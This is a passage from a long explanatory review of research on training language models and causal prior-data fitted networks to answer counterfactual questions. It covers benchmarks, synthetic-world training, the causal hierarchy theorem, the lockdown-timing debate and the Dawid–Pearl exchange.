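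They also used seven outside benchmarks, including CLadder, CaLM, CounterBench and the *Executable Counterfactuals* problems. For comparison, they trained the same models on data from CauGym, which Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) built for the same purpose in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* The average scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | No causal training | CauGym data | UniCo data |
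|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 60.2 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.6 | 63.3 | 68.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.0 |

UniCo produced some of its largest gains on *Executable Counterfactuals*, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 60.1% to 80.4%. UniCo also used SFT, so this result complicates the lesson that SFT transfers poorly. Vashishtha's SFT models were trained on one kind of program, whereas UniCo's were trained on many kinds of question in three forms. Variety in the training data may matter as much as the choice between SFT and RLVR. Dai and colleagues also limited the share of questions that a model could answer with an easier, lower-level calculation.

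CauGym's small outside gains are surprising given the result Chen and colleagues report for their own model. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a short round of SFT, then compared five methods of further training on CauGym. The best was GRPO, a form of RLVR that rates each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same problem. The resulting model scored 93.5% on CaLM's numerical questions, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3.

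CauGym's training questions come from a copy of CaLM's construction method, so the 93.5% shows how well a model can learn one family of problems, with new numbers and new graphs each time. It isn't evidence that the model would do as well on problems from another source, and nobody in these studies ran that model on the seven outside benchmarks. The comparison by Dai and colleagues doesn't test this directly either, because they trained different models on CauGym's questions by SFT, which reached only 70.2% in Chen's experiments.

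Chen and colleagues made some harder versions of CaLM's questions. The originals name the quantity to calculate, such as the "effect of treatment on the treated". When the researchers removed this instruction, the SFT model's score fell from 70.2% to 39.5%. The two reinforcement-learning models they trained with live feedback, one by GRPO, lost only about three points on average. These two also performed well with paraphrased questions, irrelevant facts and missing information. This supports the view that reinforcement learning taught the models more than how to respond to a particular phrase, at least within CaLM's family of problems.

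A printed example from CauGym suggests that the gap between the 14-billion-parameter model and o3 is less informative. In its made-up world, "appearance" is high 43.58% of the time when traffic congestion is low and 5.11% of the time when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases where congestion was low, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. The natural answer is no, since the probability would have dropped. The answer key says yes, based on subtracting the second figure from the first, which gives a positive number, 0.3847.

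A model trained on thousands of such questions can learn the convention, but o3 had no such practice. On this question type, the GRPO model scored 90% and o3 scored 30%. If CaLM's own questions follow the same convention, part of that gap comes from knowing the convention rather than from causal reasoning. Scoring rules also seem to matter a lot. Chen and colleagues recorded 5.9% for Qwen3-235B, with zero on four of the seven question types, while Dai and colleagues recorded 69.2% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B on a wider selection of CaLM questions.

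### Reasoning in medicine, law and tables

Dai and colleagues also looked for benefits outside causal problems. They used RFEval, which tests whether a model's written reasoning is consistent with its answer, on about a thousand questions each from medicine, law and table reading. The model first answers each question normally. The testers then alter its reasoning partway through and let it continue. The model counts as faithful on a question only if its reasoning is consistent with its answer both times and the alteration affects its reasoning or its answer.

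| Subject | Qwen3-4B, before training | After UniCo training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 94.6% |
| Law | 75.0% | 87.1% |
| Tables | 77.0% | 92.3% |

The model's reasoning became inconsistent after the alteration on 64.1% of medical questions before training and 3.0% after training. The three models gained an average of 20.2 points. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that causal training gives a model a "causal mindset" that it uses in ordinary reasoning.

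Under RFEval's definition, however, a model can follow an altered step to a wrong conclusion and still count as faithful, as long as it is consistent. Doctors and lawyers would have good reason to want faithful reasoning, because it lets them see what an answer depends on. But a model can faithfully explain why it believes a patient would have recovered on another drug, and still be wrong about the drug. The RFEval results do not show whether the training makes a model right about real counterfactuals, and Dai and colleagues do not claim broad gains on general-purpose benchmarks.

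### When the question supplies the causal model

Frontier models still had plenty of room to improve in these studies. GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% and 60.9% on CauSim's code worlds, the most recent results for a leading model in the four studies, though stronger models have come out since. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, scored 46.1% on a sample of UniCo questions, a few points below the trained Qwen3 models. Among older systems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 46.9% of the while-loop problems in *Executable Counterfactuals*, and o4-mini solved 74.4%. Scores can't be compared across benchmarks because the scoring rules differ.

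A computer can already solve all of these problems. Vashishtha's prompts require the model to reason about the code without running it, but an AI system allowed to run code could often find the answer by trying the possible hidden values. Teaching a model to solve these problems without running code is therefore mainly worthwhile if the skill also helps where there is no program to run.

The four studies contain little evidence on that point. The questions in *Executable Counterfactuals*, CauSim, UniCo and CauGym almost always supply the causal model. UniCo gives the graph and the probabilities the solver needs, and CauGym's questions ask the language model to imagine a self-contained world with no unmentioned factors. Astorga and colleagues leave it to future work to draw on what a language model already knows about a subject.

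A few results are partial exceptions. Astorga and colleagues tested their nonsense-trained model on school mathematics problems in ordinary English that left some mechanisms partly unspecified. In one, a café's sandwiches each use either two or three pieces of bread, and the solver must work out which from the recorded facts. Accuracy on these problems rose from 13.8% to 19.4%. In Corr2Cause, one of the seven benchmarks in the UniCo study, the solver is given correlations and must infer the graph. UniCo training raised scores on it by 9.5 to 15.4 points, depending on the model.

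Two of the other benchmarks require everyday knowledge. On a set of 200 questions about causation in realistic situations, the three UniCo-trained models gained 9.2, 7.5 and 2.2 points. On Com², which tests commonsense reasoning about complex everyday events, two of the models gained 1.7 and 2.8 points, and the third lost 0.9.

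## The case that training on enough different worlds covers the real one

The language models in the previous section nearly always received the causal model in the question. Other researchers work with tables of data, such as a hospital's records, where often nobody knows the causal model. They argue that nobody needs to know it if a network has trained on so many artificial worlds that the real one resembles some of them. Given a new table, the network can base its answer on the worlds most likely to have produced that table.

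In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to predicting the effects of actions. Their network trained on millions of random causal models and needs no information about the causal graph. They were optimistic partly because TabPFN, an earlier network that learned from synthetic tables to predict one column from the others, did very well on real tables despite initial scepticism. Predicting a column requires only association, the lowest level of the ladder of causation, and Robertson and colleagues wanted to know whether the same method would work for interventions.

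### How the training works

TabPFN and Do-PFN are prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). A PFN trains on a very large number of synthetic datasets and can then make predictions about a new dataset without further training. The "prior" is the designer's choice of worlds, including how often each kind comes up. One round of Do-PFN's training goes as follows.

1. The program draws a causal model. It picks a random graph without loops, with up to ten variables, including a yes-or-no treatment and an outcome. Each variable's mechanism takes a weighted sum of its direct causes, passes it through one of three simple curves, and adds noise.
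2. The program runs the model to produce a table of between 10 and 2,200 rows. Nobody intervenes in this run, so the table can contain misleading correlations, just like ordinary records.
3. The program creates some new cases in the same world. For each one it draws the noise, notes the case's characteristics before treatment, sets the treatment at random, and calculates the outcome.
4. The network receives the table and the characteristics and treatment of a new case, but not the outcome. It returns a probability for each possible outcome.
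5. The program reveals the outcome and adjusts the network. The penalty is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The program then discards the world and generates another. Do-PFN is small, with 7.3 million parameters, and trained for 48 hours on a single graphics card.

Real data could not replace the synthetic worlds. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, point out that a network like TabPFN can train on real tables because the tables already contain the column it has to predict. A causal network needs the correct answer for any combination of characteristics and treatment, which real records do not contain.

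### What the network approximates

Let D be the table, x the characteristics of the new case, t the treatment and y the outcome, and let ψ stand for one possible causal model. The network's target is

p(y | do(t), x, D) = ∫ p(y | do(t), x, ψ) p(ψ | D) dψ

The integral is a weighted average of all the models' predictions. The first factor inside it is what model ψ predicts for this case, and the second is the weight of ψ, which is its probability given the table D. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to how often the designer draws ψ, multiplied by how likely ψ is to produce a table like D.

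Suppose a pharmacy has records of 400 customers with colds, half of whom took a remedy. Of those who took it, 60% were well within three days, compared with 40% of the others. Suppose also that a network has trained on three kinds of world, all equally common:

- The remedy raises the chance of a quick recovery from 40% to 60%, and customers decide at random whether to take it.
- The remedy does nothing, but people with mild colds recover faster and are also more likely to take it. The records do not include how bad each cold was.
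- The remedy does nothing, customers decide at random, and half of them recover quickly either way.

A doctor now gives the remedy to a new customer, and we want to know the chance of a quick recovery. The records fit the third kind of world about 3,000 times worse than the other two, so it gets almost no weight. The other two fit equally well and get half the weight each. The chance of a quick recovery is 60% if the remedy works and 50%, the overall recovery rate, if it does nothing, so the weighted average is 55%.

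During training, the network sees many tables like this one, half from worlds where the remedy works and half from worlds where mild colds explain the difference. The table doesn't show which kind of world it came from, so 55% is the prediction with the lowest average penalty across both. The network learns to make this prediction without listing the worlds or calculating their weights.

Robertson and colleagues prove that their training minimises the average distance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the network's predictions and the true distribution of outcomes across the designer's worlds. An ideally trained network would therefore make the best predictions possible from the table, on average over those worlds. The proof does not cover worlds that the designer left out, and it does not show that the data are enough to determine every causal effect.

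In the pharmacy example, the ideal answer of 55% is wrong in both of the remaining worlds. A million more records would not change it, because both worlds produce the same records. But the answer does depend on the mix of training worlds the designer chose. If worlds in which the remedy works had been nine times as common in training as worlds in which mild colds explain the difference, the answer would have been 59%.

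### What each system builds into its worlds

The four main systems differ in how they handle worlds that would produce the same data. One option is to train on all of them and have the network's output reflect the uncertainty. Another is to leave some out, so that enough data will determine the answer.

| System | Worlds in training | What it predicts | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
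| Do-PFN | Any graph without loops, including some with hidden common causes | The outcome under each treatment | Nothing about the graph |
| CausalPFN | The table includes every common cause of treatment and outcome | The average outcome under each treatment, for people with given characteristics | That no common cause is missing |
| CausalFM | Three separate collections, each with its own assumptions | The difference between the two outcomes | Which assumptions hold |
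| Use What You Know | Any graph without loops, with no hidden variables | The outcome under each treatment | As much about the graph as the user can supply |

Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues introduced CausalPFN in 2025, at about the same time as Do-PFN. Its generator uses columns from real or synthetic tables as the average outcomes with and without treatment, then adds noise. It assigns treatment using only characteristics that the network can see, which rules out hidden common causes. For the pharmacy's records, CausalPFN would in effect assume that customers with mild colds were no more likely to take the remedy, and its answer should approach 60% as the table grows. Stith and colleagues report that the CausalPFN team proved its estimates approach the truth with more data if and only if the effect is identifiable, meaning that no two training worlds produce the same data but different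 effects.

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, object that a network trained like Do-PFN may never settle on the true effect, however much data it receives. They think a person who knows the subject should first decide which assumptions are reasonable, leaving only the estimation to the network. Their system, CausalFM, therefore consists of separate networks for three situations:

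- **Back-door:** the table includes every common cause, as in CausalPFN's worlds.
- **Front-door:** there may be a hidden common cause, but the table includes a step through which the treatment has its whole effect. For the cold remedy, this might be the amount of the drug in each customer's blood.
- **Instrumental variable:** something outside the hidden cause's influence changes who gets the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. The pharmacy might have sent coupons for the remedy to customers chosen at random.

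The average effect is identifiable in each of these situations, given suitable further assumptions. But the user has to pick the right situation, which weakens the original appeal of not needing to know the structure.

Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Use What You Know*, criticise restricted systems because changing their assumptions requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute, and unrestricted systems because they give weight to worlds that any expert could rule out. Their own network trains on a wide range of graphs but also accepts a grid of facts from the user. For each pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first causes the second, −1 if it does not, and 0 if nobody knows. Indirect causes count, so a user can enter that smoking causes cancer without knowing the biological steps in between. The user can fill in many of the other entries from dates, since later events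 cannot cause earlier ones.

An example with two variables, T and Y, shows the benefit of telling the network which variable affects the other. Each unit of T adds 0.25 to Y, but the table doesn't show the direction of the effect. If Y affected T instead, changing T would not change Y. Without any facts from the user, the network predicted a half-and-half mixture of the two possibilities. When the researchers entered the correct direction, the prediction matched the true effect. An incorrect entry would presumably move the prediction away from the true effect just as effectively.

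What a network is trained to predict also matters. Do-PFN predicts outcomes, so in the pharmacy example it would give a 55% chance of recovery, just as it would if the true rate were known to be 55%. CausalPFN predicts the average outcome, and a network trained to do that on the same worlds could instead show that the rate was probably either 50% or 60%. The second answer would be more useful to a doctor deciding whether to run a trial of the remedy.

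### Results in new synthetic worlds

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of graph, with 100 new datasets for each. They compared it with TabPFN, with another standard prediction method, and with a network they named Dont-PFN, which trained on the same worlds but learned to predict ordinary records instead of the results of interventions. Do-PFN made significantly smaller errors than all three. The comparison with Dont-PFN is the most useful because it suggests that practice with interventions, not just exposure to many causal worlds, made the difference.

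Do-PFN was also nearly as accurate as DoWhy, a causal-inference program that received the correct graph. There are about four quintillion possible graphs with ten variables, so Do-PFN could have trained on only a tiny fraction of them. Yet its accuracy held up as the test graphs grew from four variables to ten. This is good evidence for the central claim that a network can handle a world that only resembles the ones it trained on.

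However, the test worlds closely resembled the training worlds, using the same three curves and drawing their weights in the same way. For Do-PFN, "any structure" means any arrangement of arrows among a few variables, with a limited choice of mechanisms.

One of the six graphs had a hidden common cause that made the true effect impossible to determine from the data. Do-PFN gave a wide range of possible outcomes for this graph, and its ranges contained the true outcome about as often as they should. Its ranges were slightly too wide on graphs where the effect could be determined. Do-PFN also had smaller errors than the other methods on the graph with the hidden cause. Robertson and colleagues suspect that the data still contain faint traces of the causal structure, which can make some effects more plausible than others.

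Not all of these networks reach the ideal, even on worlds like those they trained on. In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew fresh worlds from each system's generator and checked how often the system's 95% range contained the outcome. Do-PFN's ranges did so 93% to 95% of the time. Those from the published version of Use What You Know did so only 87% to 88% of the time, so its predictions were overconfident.

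A system's accuracy depends on the worlds it was trained on, as one would expect. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares several of the systems under different assumptions. In its default setting, CausalPFN made smaller errors than Do-PFN when the back-door assumption held, and larger errors in the front-door situation, which CausalPFN's training worlds do not include.

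Designers can respond to such gaps by adding more kinds of world. Talupula and Sharma (2026), in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals*, trained a network for industrial sensor data on worlds that change over time. Some of these worlds have feedback, which RLCausal, UniCo and CauSim all exclude. In others, two variables move together but neither affects the other, so that the network learns what a false causal effect looks like.

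### Learning both outcomes of the same case

These systems mostly answer questions about interventions, which are on the second level of the ladder. Robertson and colleagues list counterfactuals among the tasks they have yet to address.

Danisman and colleagues argue that the usual training method wastes an advantage of synthetic worlds. Do-PFN, CausalPFN and Use What You Know learn from one outcome per case, as if they were training on data from real people. But the generator sets every noise term, so it can run the same case twice, once with the treatment and once without. In joint learning, as Danisman and colleagues call it, the network has to predict both outcomes together, which no real dataset allows.

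The two outcomes together contain information that neither has alone. Among cases with the same characteristics, let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the outcome with treatment, σ₀ the standard deviation without it, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the two outcomes. The variance of the individual treatment effect is then

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

A trial can estimate σ₁ and σ₀ from different people, but not ρ, which would require both outcomes from the same person.

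The student from the first section shows how much depends on ρ. An extra hour of practice adds two marks on average, and this student did the extra hour and scored five marks above the class average. Suppose marks have a standard deviation of 3 with or without the extra hour, and the two possible marks are jointly normal.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the individual effect | Students whom the extra hour would harm | Expected mark for this student without the extra hour |
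|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 32% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 7% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0 | None | 3 |

A trial of practice would give the same results in all four rows. The student scored three marks higher than expected for someone who practised the extra hour, and ρ determines how much of that advantage would have remained without the extra hour. When ρ is 1, all of it remains, and the answer is the 3 obtained by abduction, intervention and prediction. When ρ is 0, none of it remains, and the student's actual score doesn't help answer the counterfactual question.

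The plant problem involved the same choice: the separate coins made ρ equal to 0, and the single random number made it positive.

A network that has learned the outcomes separately gives no value for ρ, and its users usually treat the outcomes as independent. Even setting ρ to the true correlation of the noise afterwards can give the wrong variance for the effect. In an example from Danisman and colleagues, noise with a variance of 1 affects both outcomes equally, so its true correlation is 1. The network's estimates of the average outcomes with and without treatment also have independent uncertainties, each with a variance of 1, so each predicted outcome has a total variance of 2. The shared noise cancels in the difference, so the correct variance of the effect is 2. Setting ρ to 1 for the predictions gives 0, and setting it to 0 gives 4. Joint learning avoids the problem because the network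 learns how the complete predictions vary together.

Danisman and colleagues retrained Do-PFN, Use What You Know and the second stage of CausalPFN in this way, keeping each system's design and training worlds. They tested the retrained systems on harder versions of Do-PFN's six graphs, with up to 50 recorded characteristics, and on random causal models with up to 50 variables. Joint learning reduced Do-PFN's error in estimating effects by 40% on the first set and 62% on the second. It reduced the error of Use What You Know by between 11% and 51%. CausalPFN did about 8% worse on the first set and did not change significantly on the second.

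They also scored the 95% ranges that the networks gave for individual effects, penalizing ranges that were wide or missed the true effect. Joint learning improved the scores of Do-PFN and Use What You Know on both sets, whatever value of ρ the researchers assumed for the original versions. It improved CausalPFN's scores on the random models but not on the six graphs. To save computing resources, the joint version of CausalPFN divided the possible outcomes into intervals 32 times as wide as the original's. When the researchers retrained the original with equally wide intervals, the joint version did better on the six graphs too.

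A joint network is trained on twice as many outcomes, which might by itself explain the improvement. To check this, Danisman and colleagues trained other networks on both outcomes of every case, but without training them to predict the two jointly. On the six graphs, joint learning still gave much better ranges for Do-PFN and Use What You Know. On the random models, its advantage over these networks was less consistent for Do-PFN.

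The network's estimate of ρ still depends on its training worlds. In the six test graphs, ρ was almost exactly 1 wherever the researchers could calculate it, because the noise is added to the outcome, as in the student's equation, and cancels when one outcome is subtracted from the other. In CausalPFN's worlds the two outcomes are less closely related, and on most tables from those worlds the joint version predicted correlations between 0.01 and 0.30, partly because of its wide intervals. Danisman and colleagues cite evidence that real outcomes are usually positively correlated, which makes independence a poor default. That evidence doesn't show which of these generators is closer to the truth for any particular question.

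### Learning abduction from examples

The idea of learning causal reasoning from many small worlds is older than causal PFNs. In 2019, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network on many small causal graphs. The network was not given the graphs, but it learned to draw causal conclusions from what it observed, and in one version of the task it answered counterfactual questions.

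In *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), Miller, Schölkopf and Guo examined a simpler counterfactual task in more detail. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on lists of number pairs. Within each list, every pair followed y = βx + u, with the same slope β but different noise u. Each list ended with a pointer to one of the pairs and a new value of x, and the network had to predict what that pair's y would have been with the new x.

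For example, the list could contain the practice hours and exam marks of a whole class, with the pointer indicating one student. The network has to estimate the slope from everyone's results and the noise from that student's own result. It therefore practises abduction without being given the equation's numbers, which the training questions in *Executable Counterfactuals* and CauSim always included.

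Transformers learned to answer these counterfactual questions for new lists, and their predictions became more accurate as the lists got longer. Older kinds of network learned to do so too, but needed more examples. When Miller and colleagues removed the transformer's attention layers, which copy information from one part of the input to another, its predictions stopped improving with longer lists. This fits their analysis that the network has to find the right pair and carry its noise over to the new calculation. Transformers also had some success with curved relationships and with noise that multiplies the result instead of adding to it.

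Miller and colleagues then varied the diversity of the training lists. The slope and noise in each list depended on a hidden setting θ (theta), and they measured diversity by the effective number of different settings, exp(H(θ)), where H is the entropy. This number is 100 if 100 settings are equally common, but much lower if a few of them account for most of the lists. Networks trained on more diverse settings made smaller errors, even on test lists whose settings came from a different distribution. Diversity therefore helped with some lists that were unusual in training.

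But in all of these lists, x affects y, there is no hidden common cause, and anyone who knows the equation can work out the noise exactly. The experiment varied the numbers within one causal structure. It supports the view that diverse training helps a network adapt to new values, but it did not test whether the network could adapt to an unfamiliar structure.

Do-PFN's results with new graphs are better evidence on that point, but they do not show how much variety is enough for real questions. Stith and colleagues report that nobody has yet published research on the quality of the worlds used to train causal PFNs. There is some evidence that more diverse worlds improve the performance of networks that only predict columns in tables, and Stith and colleagues think the same is plausible for causal PFNs.

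## The case that real questions lack the structure synthetic worlds supply

A wider variety of training worlds helps with a real question only if the solver can tell which of them the real world resembles. An RLCausal problem includes its causal model, but the woman who asks about her headache cannot supply one. Critics think that finding the variables, the graph and the mechanisms is the hard part of answering a real question, and that a solver trained on worlds where these are given has practised only the easier part.

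In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) call finding a full causal model "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings. They make an exception for sciences such as molecular biology and Newtonian physics, where researchers may know the mechanisms well enough to compute any counterfactual. Elsewhere, researchers have to work with partial knowledge, such as a causal graph. In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues write that the environment has a complete structural causal model, but an AI system has only a simplified picture of it. They reject the idea that more data, memory and computing power would eventually solve every decision problem.

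### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

In the 2020 paper, Bareinboim, Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved the causal hierarchy theorem. Under this theorem, complete knowledge of one level of the ladder of causation is almost never enough to answer every question on the level above. Someone with unlimited records still could not work out the results of some actions, and running every possible experiment as well would still leave some counterfactual questions unanswered.

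The precise version concerns causal models without loops, with finitely many observed variables that each take finitely many values. Let M* be the true model. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches M* on all the lower level's probabilities also matches it on all the higher level's. If counterfactuals collapsed to interventions, for example, any model that matched every experiment would give the correct counterfactuals, even if its equations were wrong.

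Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues describe each model by its counterfactual probabilities, so each model is a point in a finite-dimensional space. They prove that the models in which any collapse occurs have Lebesgue measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in that space. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of being one of these exceptions.

There are exceptions. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y := X. Experiments would show that Y always matches the value the experimenter gives X, so every model that fits the experiments must copy X to Y, which determines the counterfactuals. Noise usually prevents this. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different definition of "almost never".

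The theorem guarantees only that some question on the higher level stays open, which may not be a question anyone wants to ask. The difference between models can also be tiny. In one of the paper's examples, two models give the same result for every experiment and differ by half a percentage point on a counterfactual. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues also warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result, because assumptions about the causal model can settle what the data leave open. A network trained on synthetic worlds may therefore be right about a real counterfactual, but where the data don't determine the answer, it depends on assumptions from its training.

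### Two worlds that no experiment can tell apart

Sometimes the disagreement is as large as possible. In an example adapted from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether a patient receives a treatment T, and a second fair coin, U, stands for everything else that affects recovery. Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. In world A, Y := U. In world B, Y := U for untreated patients and Y := 1 − U for treated ones.

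| U | World A, untreated | World A, treated | World B, untreated | World B, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays ill | Stays ill | Stays ill | Recovers |
| 1 | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Stays ill |

The treatment makes no difference to anyone in world A and reverses the outcome for everyone in world B. But half the patients recover in every column, so a trial of any size would show 50% recovery with and without treatment in both worlds.

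A patient who received the treatment and recovered must have U = 1 in world A, so she would certainly have recovered without it. In world B, she must have U = 0, so she would certainly have stayed ill without the treatment.

Suppose a network trains on a mixture in which 90% of the worlds are of type A and 10% are of type B, and learns to do perfect Bayesian inference. It then receives the records of n patients. In both worlds, each of the four combinations of treatment and outcome has probability 1/4, so the probability of world A given the records is

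0.9 × (1/4)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1/4)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1/4)ⁿ] = 0.9

The network therefore gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient would have recovered anyway, whether it is given ten records or ten million. If the designer had reversed the mixture, the probability would have been 0.1. A randomised trial could have settled the pharmacy example, but no trial of the treatment can separate A from B.

Tests on new synthetic worlds from the same generator would not expose the problem. In those worlds, 90% of the patients in this position would have recovered anyway, so the network would look calibrated. In a real hospital, nobody could check the 0.9, because nobody can observe whether a patient would have recovered anyway.

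Joint learning faces the same difficulty. The correlation ρ between a patient's two outcomes is 1 in world A and −1 in world B. A network trained jointly on the 90–10 mixture would estimate ρ as 0.8. Danisman and colleagues acknowledge that real data can only bound ρ. They argue that joint learning still beats picking a value by hand, because the network gives more weight to worlds that fit the table, and its estimate improves as the table grows. This is true when a larger table rules out some of the worlds, but no table rules out A or B, so the estimate would stay at 0.8.

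Knowing the causal graph would help here, since world A has no arrow from treatment to recovery. But it would not help with the gardener's plant, where both arrangements of the noise had the same graph.

### Deciding what the question means

In worlds A and B, the treatment and what counts as recovery are at least clear. Many real questions need work before anyone can write an equation. One example is how many people in England would have died in the first wave of Covid-19 if the government had imposed its first lockdown a week earlier, in March 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates that about 23,000 fewer people would have died by 1 July.

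Researchers have given different answers, partly because they changed different things. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London moved only the lockdown, and their estimate of deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400). In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) also moved the voluntary social distancing that began a week before the lockdown, and their estimate of deaths by 1 June fell from about 46,000 to 12,000.

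The growth rates that Arnold and colleagues estimated show how much this choice matters. Daily cases grew by about 21% a day at first and 6% a day under voluntary distancing, then fell by 4% a day under lockdown. Moving both measures a week earlier replaces a week of 21% growth with a week of 4% decline, which cuts later daily cases to about a fifth. Moving only the lockdown replaces a week of 6% growth with the same decline, which cuts them to about half. "A week earlier" therefore describes at least two different changes, although this does not explain the whole gap, because the two teams also used different models and end dates.

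Someone also has to decide what stays the same, including whether people would have obeyed a lockdown as closely when fewer had died, and whether it would also have ended a week earlier. Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, which a count that stops in July would miss. The reason for the earlier date also matters. If ministers had acted sooner because the hospitals were already filling up, the epidemic would have been further along. The intervention step of a counterfactual calculation leaves out such reasons because it changes the date and nothing before it, which may or may not be what the questioner means.

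Modellers must also choose which variables and mechanisms to include. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the version of the model that the Imperial team had released in 2020. In its simplest form, that model tracked 684 quantities in each region, yet it left out infections caught in hospital and did not separate the effects of the weather from those of government measures. It also allowed the trend in transmission to change on only 12 dates, which the team had chosen to match government announcements and measures.

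Wood and Wit let transmission vary smoothly instead, and changed two assumptions about the timing of the illness to match published figures. The original model kept R, the average number of people each infected person infects, well above 1 until the eve of the March lockdown. In the new version, R had probably dropped below 1 some days earlier. Wood and Wit concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the original model to say how many people would have died with a different lockdown date. They add that this does not mean lockdowns had no effect. Their version still shares most of its structure with the model they criticise. Both teams used largely the same hospital and death records, but these were not enough to settle their disagreement about the mechanism.

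A synthetic version of the lockdown question would settle all of this in advance, so a model trained on it would get no practice making the decisions these researchers disagreed about.

There is some direct evidence that language models struggle to decide what to hold fixed. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues gave models 2,377 short everyday scenarios and asked them to rewrite each one as if something had been different. In one, a surgeon sees a clear fracture on a scan and schedules an operation, and the model has to rewrite the story as if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote it so that the bone was never broken, which makes physiotherapy sensible but changes a fact that came before the decision. The leading models in the study averaged 53.94%.

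Newer models may do better, and some people might read the request as asking them to invent a patient who needed physiotherapy. Raghavan and colleagues tried to prevent that reading by wording each request in three ways, and they checked their intended answers against human judgments. They also removed scenarios with ambiguous causal relations, a rule that would have excluded the lockdown question.

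### Dawid's objection and Pearl's reply

The statistician Philip Dawid raises a more basic objection in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000). He argues that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or test the assumptions made about it, even though conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considers counterfactuals unnecessary for predicting what an action will do. A person with a headache can compare the chances of relief with and without aspirin and choose the better option. Dawid accepts that counterfactuals are relevant when the headache has gone and the person asks whether the aspirin was responsible, but he warns that the answer may remain ambiguous even with unlimited data.

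Dawid also holds that if no observation can distinguish two models, they should lead to the same conclusions. Worlds A and B violate this rule because they lead to opposite conclusions about the patient who recovered. By this standard, nobody should accept the network's 0.9 as a finding about her, because only the training mixture supports it.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies that counterfactuals are no more mysterious than scientific laws. Ohm's law predicts what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. Nobody can pass two currents through the same resistor at once, but engineers can still test the law. Pearl likewise treats the aspirin question as a prediction about the next headache. If aspirin really cured the first one, the person should be more likely than average to benefit from it again. Researchers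 can check this by following people through many headaches, provided the people do not change.

Pearl's test would work in worlds A and B if U were a lasting trait, such as a gene. Doctors could treat each patient during one illness and not during the next. Patients in world A would have the same outcome both times, and patients in world B would have opposite outcomes. But if U is a fresh coin toss for each illness, the results will show no pattern in either world, and the question about the first illness will remain unanswered. Some cases also cannot be repeated, such as the events of March 2020 or the illness of a patient who has died.

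Pearl also points out that some assumptions about counterfactuals have testable consequences. One is monotonicity, which here means that the treatment never prevents a recovery. Assuming monotonicity would rule out world B and settle the question. But world B produces the same data as world A, where monotonicity is true, so the assumption would pass every test in world B even though it is false for half the patients there.

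He also argues that a counterfactual claim worth caring about must affect some later decision, and that the success of that decision then tests the claim. This works for a doctor who will see the patient again, but less well for a court that awards damages because a patient would have lived with proper care. Although the award has serious consequences, nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the court was right.

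### Background knowledge as a source of structure

Supporters of synthetic training can reply that real questions come with context. A doctor would dismiss world B because no known drug reverses the outcome for every patient. That judgment comes from chemistry, laboratory work and experience with other drugs, none of which appears in the trial's records. Researchers can also measure more variables. If U is a gene, a trial that tested patients for it would show whether the treatment reversed their outcomes. Using background knowledge and taking new measurements are both consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which applies to a fixed set of observed variables with no further assumptions.

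Language models have learned a lot of background knowledge from text, so they might supply the missing structure themselves. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2024) tries this with news articles. A language model reads an article, lists the events as variables, and draws an arrow wherever the text describes one event as causing another. It also suggests hidden factors that might have influenced the events. A second model can merge the graphs from several articles. A language model then uses abduction, intervention and prediction to work out how the events would have changed.

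The method gave plausible results on real news, but nobody could check the counterfactual answers, so a language model evaluated the graphs instead. For a test with known answers, Gendron and colleagues used synthetic questions from CLadder. The models, including GPT-4o, sometimes failed even when given the correct graph, mainly because of errors in the prediction step.

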